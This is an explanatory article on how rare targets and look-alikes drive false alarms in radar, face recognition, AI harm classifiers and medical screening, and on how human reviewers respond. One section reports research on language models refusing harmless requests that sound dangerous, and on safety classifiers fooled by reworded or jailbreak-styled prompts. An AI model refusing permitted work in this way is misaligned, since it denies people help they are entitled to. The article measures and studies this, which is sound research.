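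All these statistics describe how busy a background is, which is only a rough guide to how many look-alikes it contains. A single inflatable tank on bare sand would barely change Schmieder and Weathersby's measure, though it might fool every observer. Schmieder and Weathersby also used simulated backgrounds, and their observers knew they were being tested.

### How radar trades false alarms for misses

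A radar divides its field of view into cells and reports a target wherever the echo exceeds a threshold. Rain, waves and the ground also return echoes. A *constant-false-alarm-rate* (CFAR) detector estimates the background from neighbouring cells and sets the threshold at a multiple of that estimate. The textbook *Target Detection by Marine Radar* explains that echoes from rain add to the receiver's noise, so the threshold has to rise to keep the false-alarm rate constant, and the radar then detects fewer targets.

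A standard simple model shows how large this cost can be. Let B be the average power of the background, S the average power of the target's echo and T the threshold. If both signals fluctuate randomly, following an exponential distribution, then

false alarm rate per cell = e^(−T/B)

sensitivity = e^(−T/(B + S))

Suppose the target's echo is 100 times as strong as the noise in clear air, and rain makes the background ten times stronger.

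| Conditions | False alarm rate per cell | Targets detected |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1 in 1,000,000 | 87% |
| Rain, old threshold | 1 in 4 | 88% |
| Rain, threshold raised tenfold | 1 in 1,000,000 | 28% |

A radar that examined a million cells in the rain would raise about 250,000 false alarms with the old threshold. The new threshold would reduce that to one, but the radar would miss most of the targets. An operator who saw only the false alarm rate would not notice any change.

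The method also relies on the background behaving as the model assumes. *Analysis of high-resolution land clutter* examined echoes from a fixed radar at Malvern and found that small areas with unusual echoes caused most of the false alarms, as expected from the mixture model. A CFAR detector with a variable rule did better there than two standard designs, but results from one site do not show that the rule would work elsewhere.

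CFAR cannot distinguish a convincing decoy from a real vehicle. A metal decoy in an empty field stands out from the neighbouring cells just as a real vehicle would, so the detector passes both on to a later recognition stage. That stage needs information other than the strength of the echo to tell them apart.

### Larger databases and similar faces

Face recognition has been tested on a much larger scale. In *Face Recognition*, a presentation of NIST's evaluations, Grother (2026) describes searching a database that held a 2004 portrait of the presenter and photos of 12 million other people. Ten recent algorithms ranked the portrait first even when the search photo showed his head turned by 90 degrees. So sensitivity has improved greatly, but false matches depend on who else is in the database.

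NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) defines the false positive rate of a search in terms of both the threshold and the number of people enrolled. If each comparison with a stranger has a probability m of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, a search of N strangers produces at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − m)^N. If m is one in a million, this probability is 0.1% for a database of 1,000 people, 10% for 100,000 and 63% for a million. A search of 12 million would produce 12 false matches on average. To limit false matches to one search in 1,000 for a database that size, the operator would need a threshold that reduces m to about one in 12 billion.

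The value of m varies with the people compared. Grother shows results for one algorithm at a single threshold, meant to allow three false matches per 100,000 comparisons. Among men aged 20 to 35, it wrongly matched about one pair in 24,000 from eastern Europe and one in 1,550 from West Africa. In a separate set of database searches, with the threshold set for a false positive in one search in 500, the highlighted algorithm produced one in about 16 searches for East Asian women and one in about 1,300 for eastern European men. These comparisons do not show why the rates differ, but a threshold chosen for a mixed population could clearly fail in a city where most people belong to one of the groups that are wrongly matched more often.

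Poor images can also create look-alikes, rather than just making the system more cautious as an operator might expect. Grother reports that very low-resolution images, such as 32 by 24 pixels, can get high similarity scores even when they show different people, and that turning the head raises both false matches and misses.

Twins remain the hardest case. Hanaoka and colleagues found that newer algorithms were better on ordinary police photographs but no better at telling same-sex twins apart. The few algorithms with low error rates on identical twins also failed to match two photographs of the same person, so they were no improvement. The test used only 698 pairs of twins, and some of the records were wrong or incomplete, but these flaws are unlikely to explain an error rate above 99% on identical twins. By Grother's figures, about 0.7% of people in the US are identical twins. If a database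 covered the whole population, roughly one search in 140 would be for someone whose identical twin was also in it.

The iris has long appealed to engineers because its texture differs even between identical twins. NIST's iris evaluation cites work by John Daugman, who found only a small correlation between twins' irises when he used the traditional matching method. He later noted a much stronger correlation with some newer deep-learning methods. A software update can therefore turn two people into look-alikes and weaken a sensor's advantage, even though neither their eyes nor the camera has changed.

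These tests also cannot predict how often a search will be for someone who is not enrolled. Many police systems return a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores. If the wanted person is not enrolled, every candidate is wrong, and the algorithm's false alarm rate is 100%, as Grother points out. A human reviewer then has to reject them all. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US had followed mistaken face matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

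### Ten look-alikes or hundreds of random images

A larger database does harm partly because it is more likely to contain a close look-alike. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026) measured the trade-off between the number of wrong matches and how similar they are to the correct one. They tested six models that match photographs with captions. For each of 100 captions and 100 photographs, they measured how often a model preferred the correct match to a wrong one, changing only the source of the wrong matches.

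CLIP, one of the models, ranked the correct photograph for a caption above 96% of random photographs. It ranked the correct photograph above 87% of the wrong ones in SVO-Probes, a benchmark whose designers chose wrong photographs that change the subject, verb or object of the scene, and above 77% of the wrong ones that other models had retrieved for the same caption. Depending on the model, ten retrieved look-alikes made the task as hard as 200 to 430 random items did.

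One caption described a person walking down a road towards a motorcycle. All six models ranked the right photograph above the benchmark's wrong one. But the designers had not thought of the most confusing alternative, a wrong photograph that turned up in the retrieval results, and five of the models ranked it above the right one.

On a second benchmark, SugarCrepe, the designers' wrong captions were instead harder than the retrieved ones. Whether a test overstates or understates the difficulty of live use therefore has to be measured for each test.

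Beňová and colleagues also found that many apparent errors were correct matches that nobody had labelled. The models' first result was correct for only 6% to 21% of searches according to the labels in SVO-Probes, but for 54% to 90% when people checked the results. Anyone who counts false alarms in a large database needs to check a sample of them by hand, since some may be real targets. The experiment doesn't give a false alarm rate for a system that has to act, because the models ranked items rather than flagging them.

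### Harmless text that resembles harmful text

Harmful text has harmless look-alikes too. HateCheck, a set of tests that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, includes harmless sentences that share vocabulary with hateful ones, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. The hate speech detectors they tested often flagged such replies. Researchers have since built similar tests for language models, including XSTest and OR-Bench, to measure *over-refusal*, the tendency to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

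*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 15 openly available models on 1,048 prompts, some of them from collections of this kind. Each model refused between 4% and 19% of the harmless prompts and between 48% and 83% of the harmful ones. Qwen3-8B, for example, at first refused a harmless request to "create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination". The team identified refusals by searching for set phrases, which missed some and miscounted others. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

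The same team then gave harm detectors an easy and a hard test. On the easy test, which used ordinary harmful and harmless requests, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one 100% of the time, after rounding. The hard test used 2,248 reworded requests. Some harmless ones contained violent words or imitated a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, while harmful ones used slang, misspellings or respectable-sounding justifications. On this test, the classifier scored the harmful request higher only 81% of the time.

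The rewording disguised the targets as well as adding look-alikes, and both changes contributed to that drop. Still, the drop shows that buyers could predict almost nothing about performance on the hard test from a perfect score on the easy one.

### Comparing detectors at the same false alarm rate

A detector can always catch more targets by flagging more of everything, so Mishra and colleagues compared detectors at the same false alarm rate. They measured the share of harmless prompts that each language model refused, typically 4.5%, and set the other detectors' thresholds to flag the same share. They then counted the harmful prompts that each detector caught.

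| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the request | 23% |
| Classifier based only on word frequencies | 24% |
| The language model's own refusals | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard checks a language model's internal activity for signs of harm. Its developers meant it to catch harmful requests that the model would answer. It did worse than the model's own refusals when applied at the end of the request. It did better just before the reply, but its score there largely followed the model's decision on whether to refuse, so it would be a poor confirmation step.

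The matched rate makes the comparison fair, but the false positive rate on ordinary requests in live use should be lower than 4.5%, because every harmless prompt in the test was a deliberate look-alike. The threshold also depended on only about 24 flagged harmless prompts per model, so small differences between detectors are unreliable.

### Changing the base rate in medical images

Medical researchers can isolate the base-rate effect by changing the mix of cases in a test without changing the cases themselves. In the RARE25 challenge, 11 teams built systems to find early cancerous growth, or neoplasia, in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that raises the risk of cancer. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports the results on more than 26,000 images that the teams had not seen.

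About 12% of these images showed neoplasia. With the threshold set to find 90% of the neoplasia images, the best system's precision was 32%. The organisers then repeatedly drew smaller samples of the neoplasia images to get one for every 100 others, the ratio they expect in routine surveillance. The system's median precision fell to 3.5%, and no team reached 4%.

The 32% figure implies that the system flagged about 27% of images without neoplasia. At that rate, with one target per 100 non-targets, the precision formula gives 3.3%, close to what the organisers measured. As with the stock-index detector, nearly all of the drop was predictable from the first result.

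A threshold that suits one base rate can also be wrong for another. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that a tuned decision rule may stop being the best one when prevalence changes, and that the most common performance measures hide this. One RARE25 entry, from the University of York, illustrates the problem. On the team's own test images, about 5% of which showed neoplasia, it had 78% precision and 66% sensitivity. That corresponds to finding 21 of 32 cases, with six false alarms among the 587 other images.

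If there were one case per 100 other images and the error rates stayed the same, the same threshold would give a precision of about 39%. Lowering the threshold to find 29 of the 32 cases reduced precision to 9% even on the team's own images, which implies nearly 300 false alarms. The system would have found eight more cases but flagged half of the healthy images.

Resampling can only rearrange existing images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) uses it to simulate changes in disease prevalence, the share of female patients and the make of scanner, but it cannot add an unfamiliar scanner or a new kind of patient. Such differences can matter, as a RARE25 team from the University of Tokyo found. Its model ranked a random neoplasia image above a random healthy one 95% of the time in tests on the training images, but only 77% of the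 time on a separate set. This measure doesn't depend on the base rate, so the drop had to come from the images. The training images came from two hospitals, while the organisers' validation and test images came from 12 hospitals.

Even the 3.5% figure may not hold in a clinic. All the images were stills from one type of endoscope, while a doctor moving a camera through a patient sees blur, bubbles and repeated views of the same spot. A different mix of cases could also change the error rates.

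### Does training on look-alikes solve the problem?

Most of these failures might only reflect gaps in the training data. If birds cause false alarms, engineers can collect thousands of pictures of birds and retrain the classifier. This often works for the look-alikes added to the training data, and Mishra and colleagues directly tested what happens with others.

Researchers trained simple classifiers, or probes, on language models' internal activity. The larger training sets had 500 or 2,000 examples each of harmful and harmless requests, and many of the harmless ones sounded alarming. The researchers then set the false alarm rate using only new harmless requests that sounded alarming. With 2,000 examples of each kind, the share of harmful requests the probes caught was 47 to 57 percentage points higher than the share the models themselves refused.

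But at the same threshold, one of these probes flagged 59% of harmless requests that imitated jailbreaks, while the language models refused only 4% of them. One such request wrapped a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science in a fictitious system upgrade. When the team used these requests to set the threshold, the probes did worse than the models' refusals. The team thought the training had moved the false alarms from requests with alarming words to requests with jailbreak wrappers, without reducing them.

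The gain also depended on the classifier's input. A classifier trained on the same examples, but using a standard numerical summary of the text instead of the model's internal activity, improved on the refusals by only three points. Training on look-alikes cannot help if the input has lost the details that tell them apart. For example, Hanaoka and colleagues note that many face matchers shrink or compress their images, which would remove the skin texture that might distinguish twins.

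Face morph detectors are also less reliable on unfamiliar targets. A morph blends two people's faces into one image so that both can use the same passport. Grother reports that software examining a single image can work well on morphs from a program included in its training data, but does not generalise to morphing methods outside that data. Comparing the passport photo with a live picture of the traveller generalises better, because the live picture adds information about who is there.

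Beňová and colleagues found that the wrong photographs that fooled one model were often hard for others too, even though each had kept them out of its own top ten. Developers can therefore use one system's mistakes to find some of another's look-alikes before deployment. This works best where look-alikes are stable and someone can collect them, as with birds around an airport, and less well where an opponent can invent new ones.

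Developers usually test a retrained classifier on examples set aside from the same sources as its training data, which can hide what it has not learned. Mishra and colleagues' detectors were nearly perfect on such examples. A more informative test leaves a whole kind of look-alike out of the training data. A developer with pictures of gulls, kites and balloons could train on two of these and test on the third, then repeat this until each has been left out once. The resulting error rates would not reliably predict performance on a fourth kind, but they would give some idea of how badly the classifier does on look-alikes it has not seen.

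## Experiments on people who check rare alarms

A common answer to low precision is to have a person confirm each flag before the system acts. That person sees only flagged cases, so the base rate they face is the classifier's precision. At the birdless airport, 9% of the guard's alarms are drones, compared with 0.1% of all objects in the sky, so the classifier makes the guard's job much easier. But in the migration season, only 0.9% of the alarms are drones. Psychologists have tested how well people find targets at about both of these rates.

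### The low-prevalence effect

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects, a rough imitation of baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did and 30% when one in 100 did. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. When a person does the checking, the base rate affects sensitivity, even though the precision formula treats them as separate inputs.

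Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the hospital.

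The two readings differed in setting as well as base rate, because a hospital can't give radiologists a normal working day in which half of the patients have cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation doesn't explain the result, since radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. If the radiologists had only become stricter about calling a case positive, the normal-curve model predicts a rate of about 10% in the clinic, so they may also have been worse at telling cancer cases from healthy ones. But with 50 healthy cases, 20% is only ten false alarms, too few to settle the question.

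The effect may be larger for the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They had less practice with the rare items, and they were not professionals. But Buser (2023) reports in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that professional screeners also showed the low-prevalence effect in a laboratory test.

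Not every study finds more misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found no increase for rare lesions, possibly because the task was easy. In an earlier laboratory study that Evans and colleagues discuss, Gur and colleagues found that the base rate did not change how well radiologists ranked abnormal images above normal ones. A later analysis of the same data found that the radiologists' confidence did change, which suggests that their threshold had moved.

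*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data, so the size of the shift is much less certain than its direction, and the true average may be lower.

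A stricter threshold may be right, because the threshold that minimizes the total harm from misses and false alarms also rises as targets become rarer. Evans and colleagues think caution about rare events is usually sensible, though perhaps not in medical screening, where a miss is worse than a false alarm.

### Remedies for missed targets

Making people search longer or more carefully has mostly failed to stop them from missing rare targets more often than common ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes studies that used eye trackers to show people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, split each image into two halves shown in turn, or made people wait before answering. None of these methods removed the low-prevalence effect. Filming people improved their detection overall but did not narrow the gap between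 rare and common targets. Studies of having two people search have produced conflicting results.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention, based on a comparison of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. When Buser had airport screeners inspect X-ray images for an hour, those who took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes did no better than those who took none, although regular breaks might be expected to help if lapses of attention cause most misses. In a four-month field study, screeners' hit rate fell with time only when they had many images to check per minute.

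The most successful remedy makes targets seem more common. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task in 2007, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one increased detection. That change interrupted the search with short bursts of trials in which targets were frequent and people learned whether each answer was right. The bursts also increased false alarms.

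Becker and colleagues tested this again with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. The students did 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which had a target, and 50 extra trials with feedback. The extra trials improved detection whether they came in one burst or were spread throughout the task. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, although a change would be hard to detect at such low rates. In later experiments, the extra trials mostly improved detection of targets that resembled the ones in those trials. A guard who practises on quadcopters may therefore be no better at noticing a fixed-wing drone.

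Airports already do something similar. According to Buser, they project pictures of fictional weapons onto about 1% to 4% of the X-ray images of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure their performance. An airport needs about 100 such images per screener for a reasonably reliable measurement. An earlier study found that a third of the projected images looked unrealistic, so screeners could learn to spot the fakes instead of the weapons. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cancers did not improve sensitivity over the simpler method of having two people read each case.

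Another approach is to ask people which item most resembles the target, instead of whether a target is present. When researchers tried this, the low-prevalence effect disappeared, but people had to pick an item in every image, including the great majority with no target. A follow-up study added a second step in which people said whether the chosen item was a target, and the effect returned.

Feedback can help or harm, depending on which cases it covers. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift towards a stricter threshold was larger when people learned the correct answer after every trial. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. In the bursts, feedback reminds people that targets exist. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that people missed fewer targets when false feedback exaggerated how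 many they had missed. An employer would struggle to keep using false feedback once staff found out.

### When rare targets make people less strict

People can also react to rarity in the opposite way, by counting more things as the rare kind. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer. Telling people that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent it, nor did paying them to be consistent.

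This seems to contradict the low-prevalence effect, but Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, reproduced both effects with the same dots. When they reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%, people who received no feedback called more of the ambiguous dots blue, while those who learned the right answer after each dot called fewer blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they say "no" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms.

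The widening is less dependable than the first study implied. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, it did not appear when people had just completed a session with feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe later studies of road hazards and cancerous blood cells, in which withholding feedback stopped people from becoming stricter but did not reliably make them more lenient. For skin lesions, the widening was weak.

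A reviewer's threshold may therefore drift in either direction when the classifier's precision changes. A fraud analyst who hears back from every customer gets feedback like that in the low-prevalence experiments, while a content moderator who never learns whether a removal was right is closer to Levari's participants. To detect the drift in either case, an operator needs to mix cases with known answers into the reviewer's queue.

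### Following a wrong suggestion

A person who reviews flags also knows what the machine concluded. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being shown suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

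Some of these errors might have occurred anyway, because cases that mislead a machine can also mislead a person. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested this by hiding the AI's suggestion from some doctors. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if its suggestion was visible and in 19 of 47 (40%) if it was hidden. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance, but the 40% shows that doctors can often make the same error as the AI without seeing its suggestion.

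Smaller effects appear in other settings. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people interpreting X-ray images gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points for students). At these rates, the advice would do more harm than good if it were right less than about a quarter of the time, or less than about 42% of the time for students. Many classifiers have lower precision than that when targets are rare, although people would presumably learn to discount such poor advice.

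People vary widely in how readily they defer to a machine. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, though they reported trusting them less. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists mostly relied on their own judgment. Specialists looking at familiar images can check a suggestion themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and that giving the machine's reasons does not consistently help.

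Experience with a faulty system may not correct the problem. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them, whatever they thought of AI beforehand. Warnings are more promising: in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), they reduced a biased AI's influence on people classifying fictitious tissue samples. But a one-off experiment cannot show whether a warning still works after months of routine use.

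### When most alarms are false

People who learn that a system is usually wrong may stop responding to it. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students a task with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of genuine alarms. Someone who does this and can't tell real alarms from false ones will ignore about three-quarters of the real ones when 25% of alarms are genuine.

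Better information can keep people from ignoring real alarms after many false ones. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) studied collision warnings at five US control centres. Nearly half of the alerts were false, yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore real ones. They could see the traffic for themselves and often redirected aircraft before the alert sounded.

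### Mistaking accuracy for precision

Before reviewers have such experience, they may badly overestimate how often a flag is right. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978), in *Interpretation by physicians of clinical laboratory results*, asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false positive rate. About 2% of people who test positive would have the disease. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and the most common answer was 95%. Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, described a similar problem in which the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram was about 8%. Roughly 95 out of 100 doctors estimated it at about 75%.

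Eddy's question is easier to answer when it is stated in counts: of 1,000 women, ten have cancer, and eight of them test positive, as do 95 of the 990 without cancer. How many of the women who test positive have cancer? Psychologists call such counts *natural frequencies*. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to improve Bayesian reasoning without instruction*, gave students 15 problems of this kind and found that natural frequencies raised the share of correct solutions from 16% to 46%. A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found a smaller improvement, from 4% to 24%, so most people still get the answer wrong even with counts.

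Operators can spare reviewers the calculation by telling them how many of the last 1,000 flags were real. This should reduce misplaced trust in the machine, but reviewers will also learn that targets are rare, which could make them miss more. So they also need to know how harmful a miss would be.

### What a confirmation step adds

Suppose a classifier raises 1,000 flags, of which ten are real. The table applies the error rates that Evans and colleagues measured to these flags. It also includes a hypothetical reviewer who can gather new evidence, misses 5% of targets and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms.

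| Reviewer | Targets confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Radiologists' rates in the clinic | 7 | 198 | 3.4% |
| Radiologists' rates in the laboratory | 8.8 | 267 | 3.2% |
| Reviewer with new evidence | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |

With the clinic's rates, the reviewer clears 792 harmless cases but dismisses three of the ten targets, and nearly 97% of the confirmed flags are still false. With the laboratory's rates, the reviewer catches about two more targets but confirms 69 more false alarms. The likelihood ratio is between 3 and 4 in both cases, so remedies that only shift the reviewer's threshold can't make the confirmed flags reliable. The radiologists' cases also included difficult cancers and were not a set that a machine had flagged. Reviewers could do worse on real flags, which include the look-alikes that fooled the machine, or better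 if those look-alikes are obvious to people.

The strongest argument for human review is that people often have information the classifier lacks. In the simulated consultations with hidden suggestions, doctors avoided the AI's wrong diagnosis in 28 of 47 cases, though some of them may have made a different mistake. An airport officer who opens a suspicious bag can see what the X-ray showed only unclearly. Such a reviewer is more like those in the last row of the table than those in the middle two. Patriot battery crews, however, had been trained to trust the software and had only seconds to look for new evidence.

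## Trials of AI in medical screening

Some of the most thorough measurements of a classifier and human reviewers working together at a low base rate come from breast screening. Fewer than one in 100 women who attend have cancer. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and if they find something suspicious, the clinic *recalls* the woman for further tests. Those tests usually show whether she has cancer, and cancer registries later reveal many of the cancers that screening missed, so researchers can count both false alarms and misses in ordinary patients.

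### How the MASAI trial used AI

MASAI, a Swedish trial, was the first to test AI in breast screening by assigning women to it at random. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,934 women. Half had standard double reading, and half had their mammograms sorted by a program called Transpara. The program never cleared or recalled anyone by itself. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

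1. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and the second could see the first one's assessment.
3. The radiologists knew the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, they could also display marks on suspicious spots, but only after reading the images without them.
4. The radiologists decided whom to recall and took difficult cases to a joint meeting. Their instructions were to recall women with roughly the top 1% of scores, except for obvious false alarms.

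The trial's designers hoped that showing the scores would counteract the low-prevalence effect on high-risk images and reduce false alarms on low-risk ones.

### What the trial found

The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as a 12% reduction, from 93 cases to 82. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did so.

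Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) had reported earlier, in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, that radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

The gain in sensitivity may overstate the benefit to women. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused illness, in which case finding them raised the measured sensitivity without helping the women. The AI group did not have more of the least aggressive early cancers, which is reassuring, but only longer follow-up can show whether AI led to more detection of harmless cancers.

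The radiologists often overruled the software, recalling only 39% of the 655 women in its highest risk group despite their instructions. If the software had recalled the whole group by itself, about 400 women would have had further tests in addition to the 1,110 whom the radiologists recalled. At most 82 of those 400 could have had an interval cancer, since the entire AI group had only 82.

Gommers told The ASCO Post that the trial does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram (*Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*). The trial also used only one reading centre, one make of X-ray machine and one AI product. Even so, many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method, according to Lund University.

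### Most recalled women do not have cancer

Two studies outside Sweden, of similar or larger size, also found higher precision with AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German study PRAIM, in which two radiologists still read every mammogram. The software tagged clearly unsuspicious images as normal, and its "safety net" alerted radiologists when they had judged an image normal that it rated highly suspicious. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared women screened before and after a Danish region introduced AI. After the change, one radiologist read the mammograms that the software rated likely normal, and two read the rest.

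| Programme | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women without cancer recalled per 1,000 | Precision of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, standard reading | 5.0 | 14.5 | 25.5% |
| Sweden, with AI | 6.4 | 14.6 | 30.5% |
| Germany, standard reading | 5.7 | 32.6 | 14.9% |
| Germany, with AI | 6.7 | 30.7 | 17.9% |
| Denmark, before AI | 7.0 | 23.9 | 22.6% |
| Denmark, with AI | 8.2 | 16.3 | 33.6% |

Even with AI, about two-thirds of recalled women in Sweden and Denmark and four-fifths in Germany did not have cancer. In the AI group of the Swedish trial, about 7.9 women per 1,000 had a cancer found at screening or before the next screening. At that base rate, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 125 for half of the recalls to be correct, but AI-supported reading reached only about 55. Programmes accept these false alarms because a recall leads to more imaging and sometimes a biopsy, and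 doctors do not treat anyone for cancer based on a mammogram alone.

The German figures depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. In the raw counts, precision was slightly lower with AI (14.5%) than without it (15.6%). Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it for images tagged as normal but switched to their old software for the rest. This left the AI group with too many easy cases. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this imbalance by weighting the cases, and their result held up under several other methods, but the study is still weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

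The safety net provides more direct evidence. It showed radiologists 2,233 alerts about images they had just judged unsuspicious. The radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

The Danish comparison has a different weakness. The typical gap between screenings grew from 845 to 993 days, which gave cancers more time to develop and probably raised the base rate. But this can explain only a small part of the rise in precision. If false alarms had stayed at 23.9 per 1,000, the extra cancers would have raised precision from 22.6% to about 25.5%. The rest of the increase, to 33.6%, came from fewer false alarms.

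Precision also varies more between countries than it did between reading methods in any of these studies. *Comparisons of assessment pathways after abnormal mammography screening* reports precision of 25.7% in Denmark, 17.3% in Norway and 7.1% in Spain. Denmark and Norway found cancer at nearly the same rate, but Norway recalled 3.5% of women and Denmark 2.2%. Norway's sensitivity was also higher, at 76.5% against 70.0%, so its lower precision may partly reflect a lower threshold for recall.

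### The look-alikes of breast cancer

Small calcium deposits are the main cancer look-alikes for current software. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, ran two AI models on about 130,000 Norwegian mammograms. They then compared 120 mammograms that both models had placed in the top 5% for risk, from women who were not diagnosed with cancer in the next six years, with 120 high-scoring mammograms that did show cancer.

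About 70% of the spots that the models marked in the cancer-free images were calcifications alone, compared with 25% of the cancers. Most of these calcifications were *amorphous*, meaning too small or hazy to have a clear shape, while those in the cancers more often varied in shape and size. The most common sign among the cancers, at 29%, was a mass with spikes radiating from it, which did not appear in any of the cancer-free images.

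A look-alike can be easier to recognise when there is an earlier image to compare it with. The reviewing radiologists rated 93% of the cancer-free images as plainly negative when they had the woman's earlier mammograms, and 58% of a similar set when they did not. A deposit that has not changed for years is less likely to be cancer, but neither model could compare images over time.

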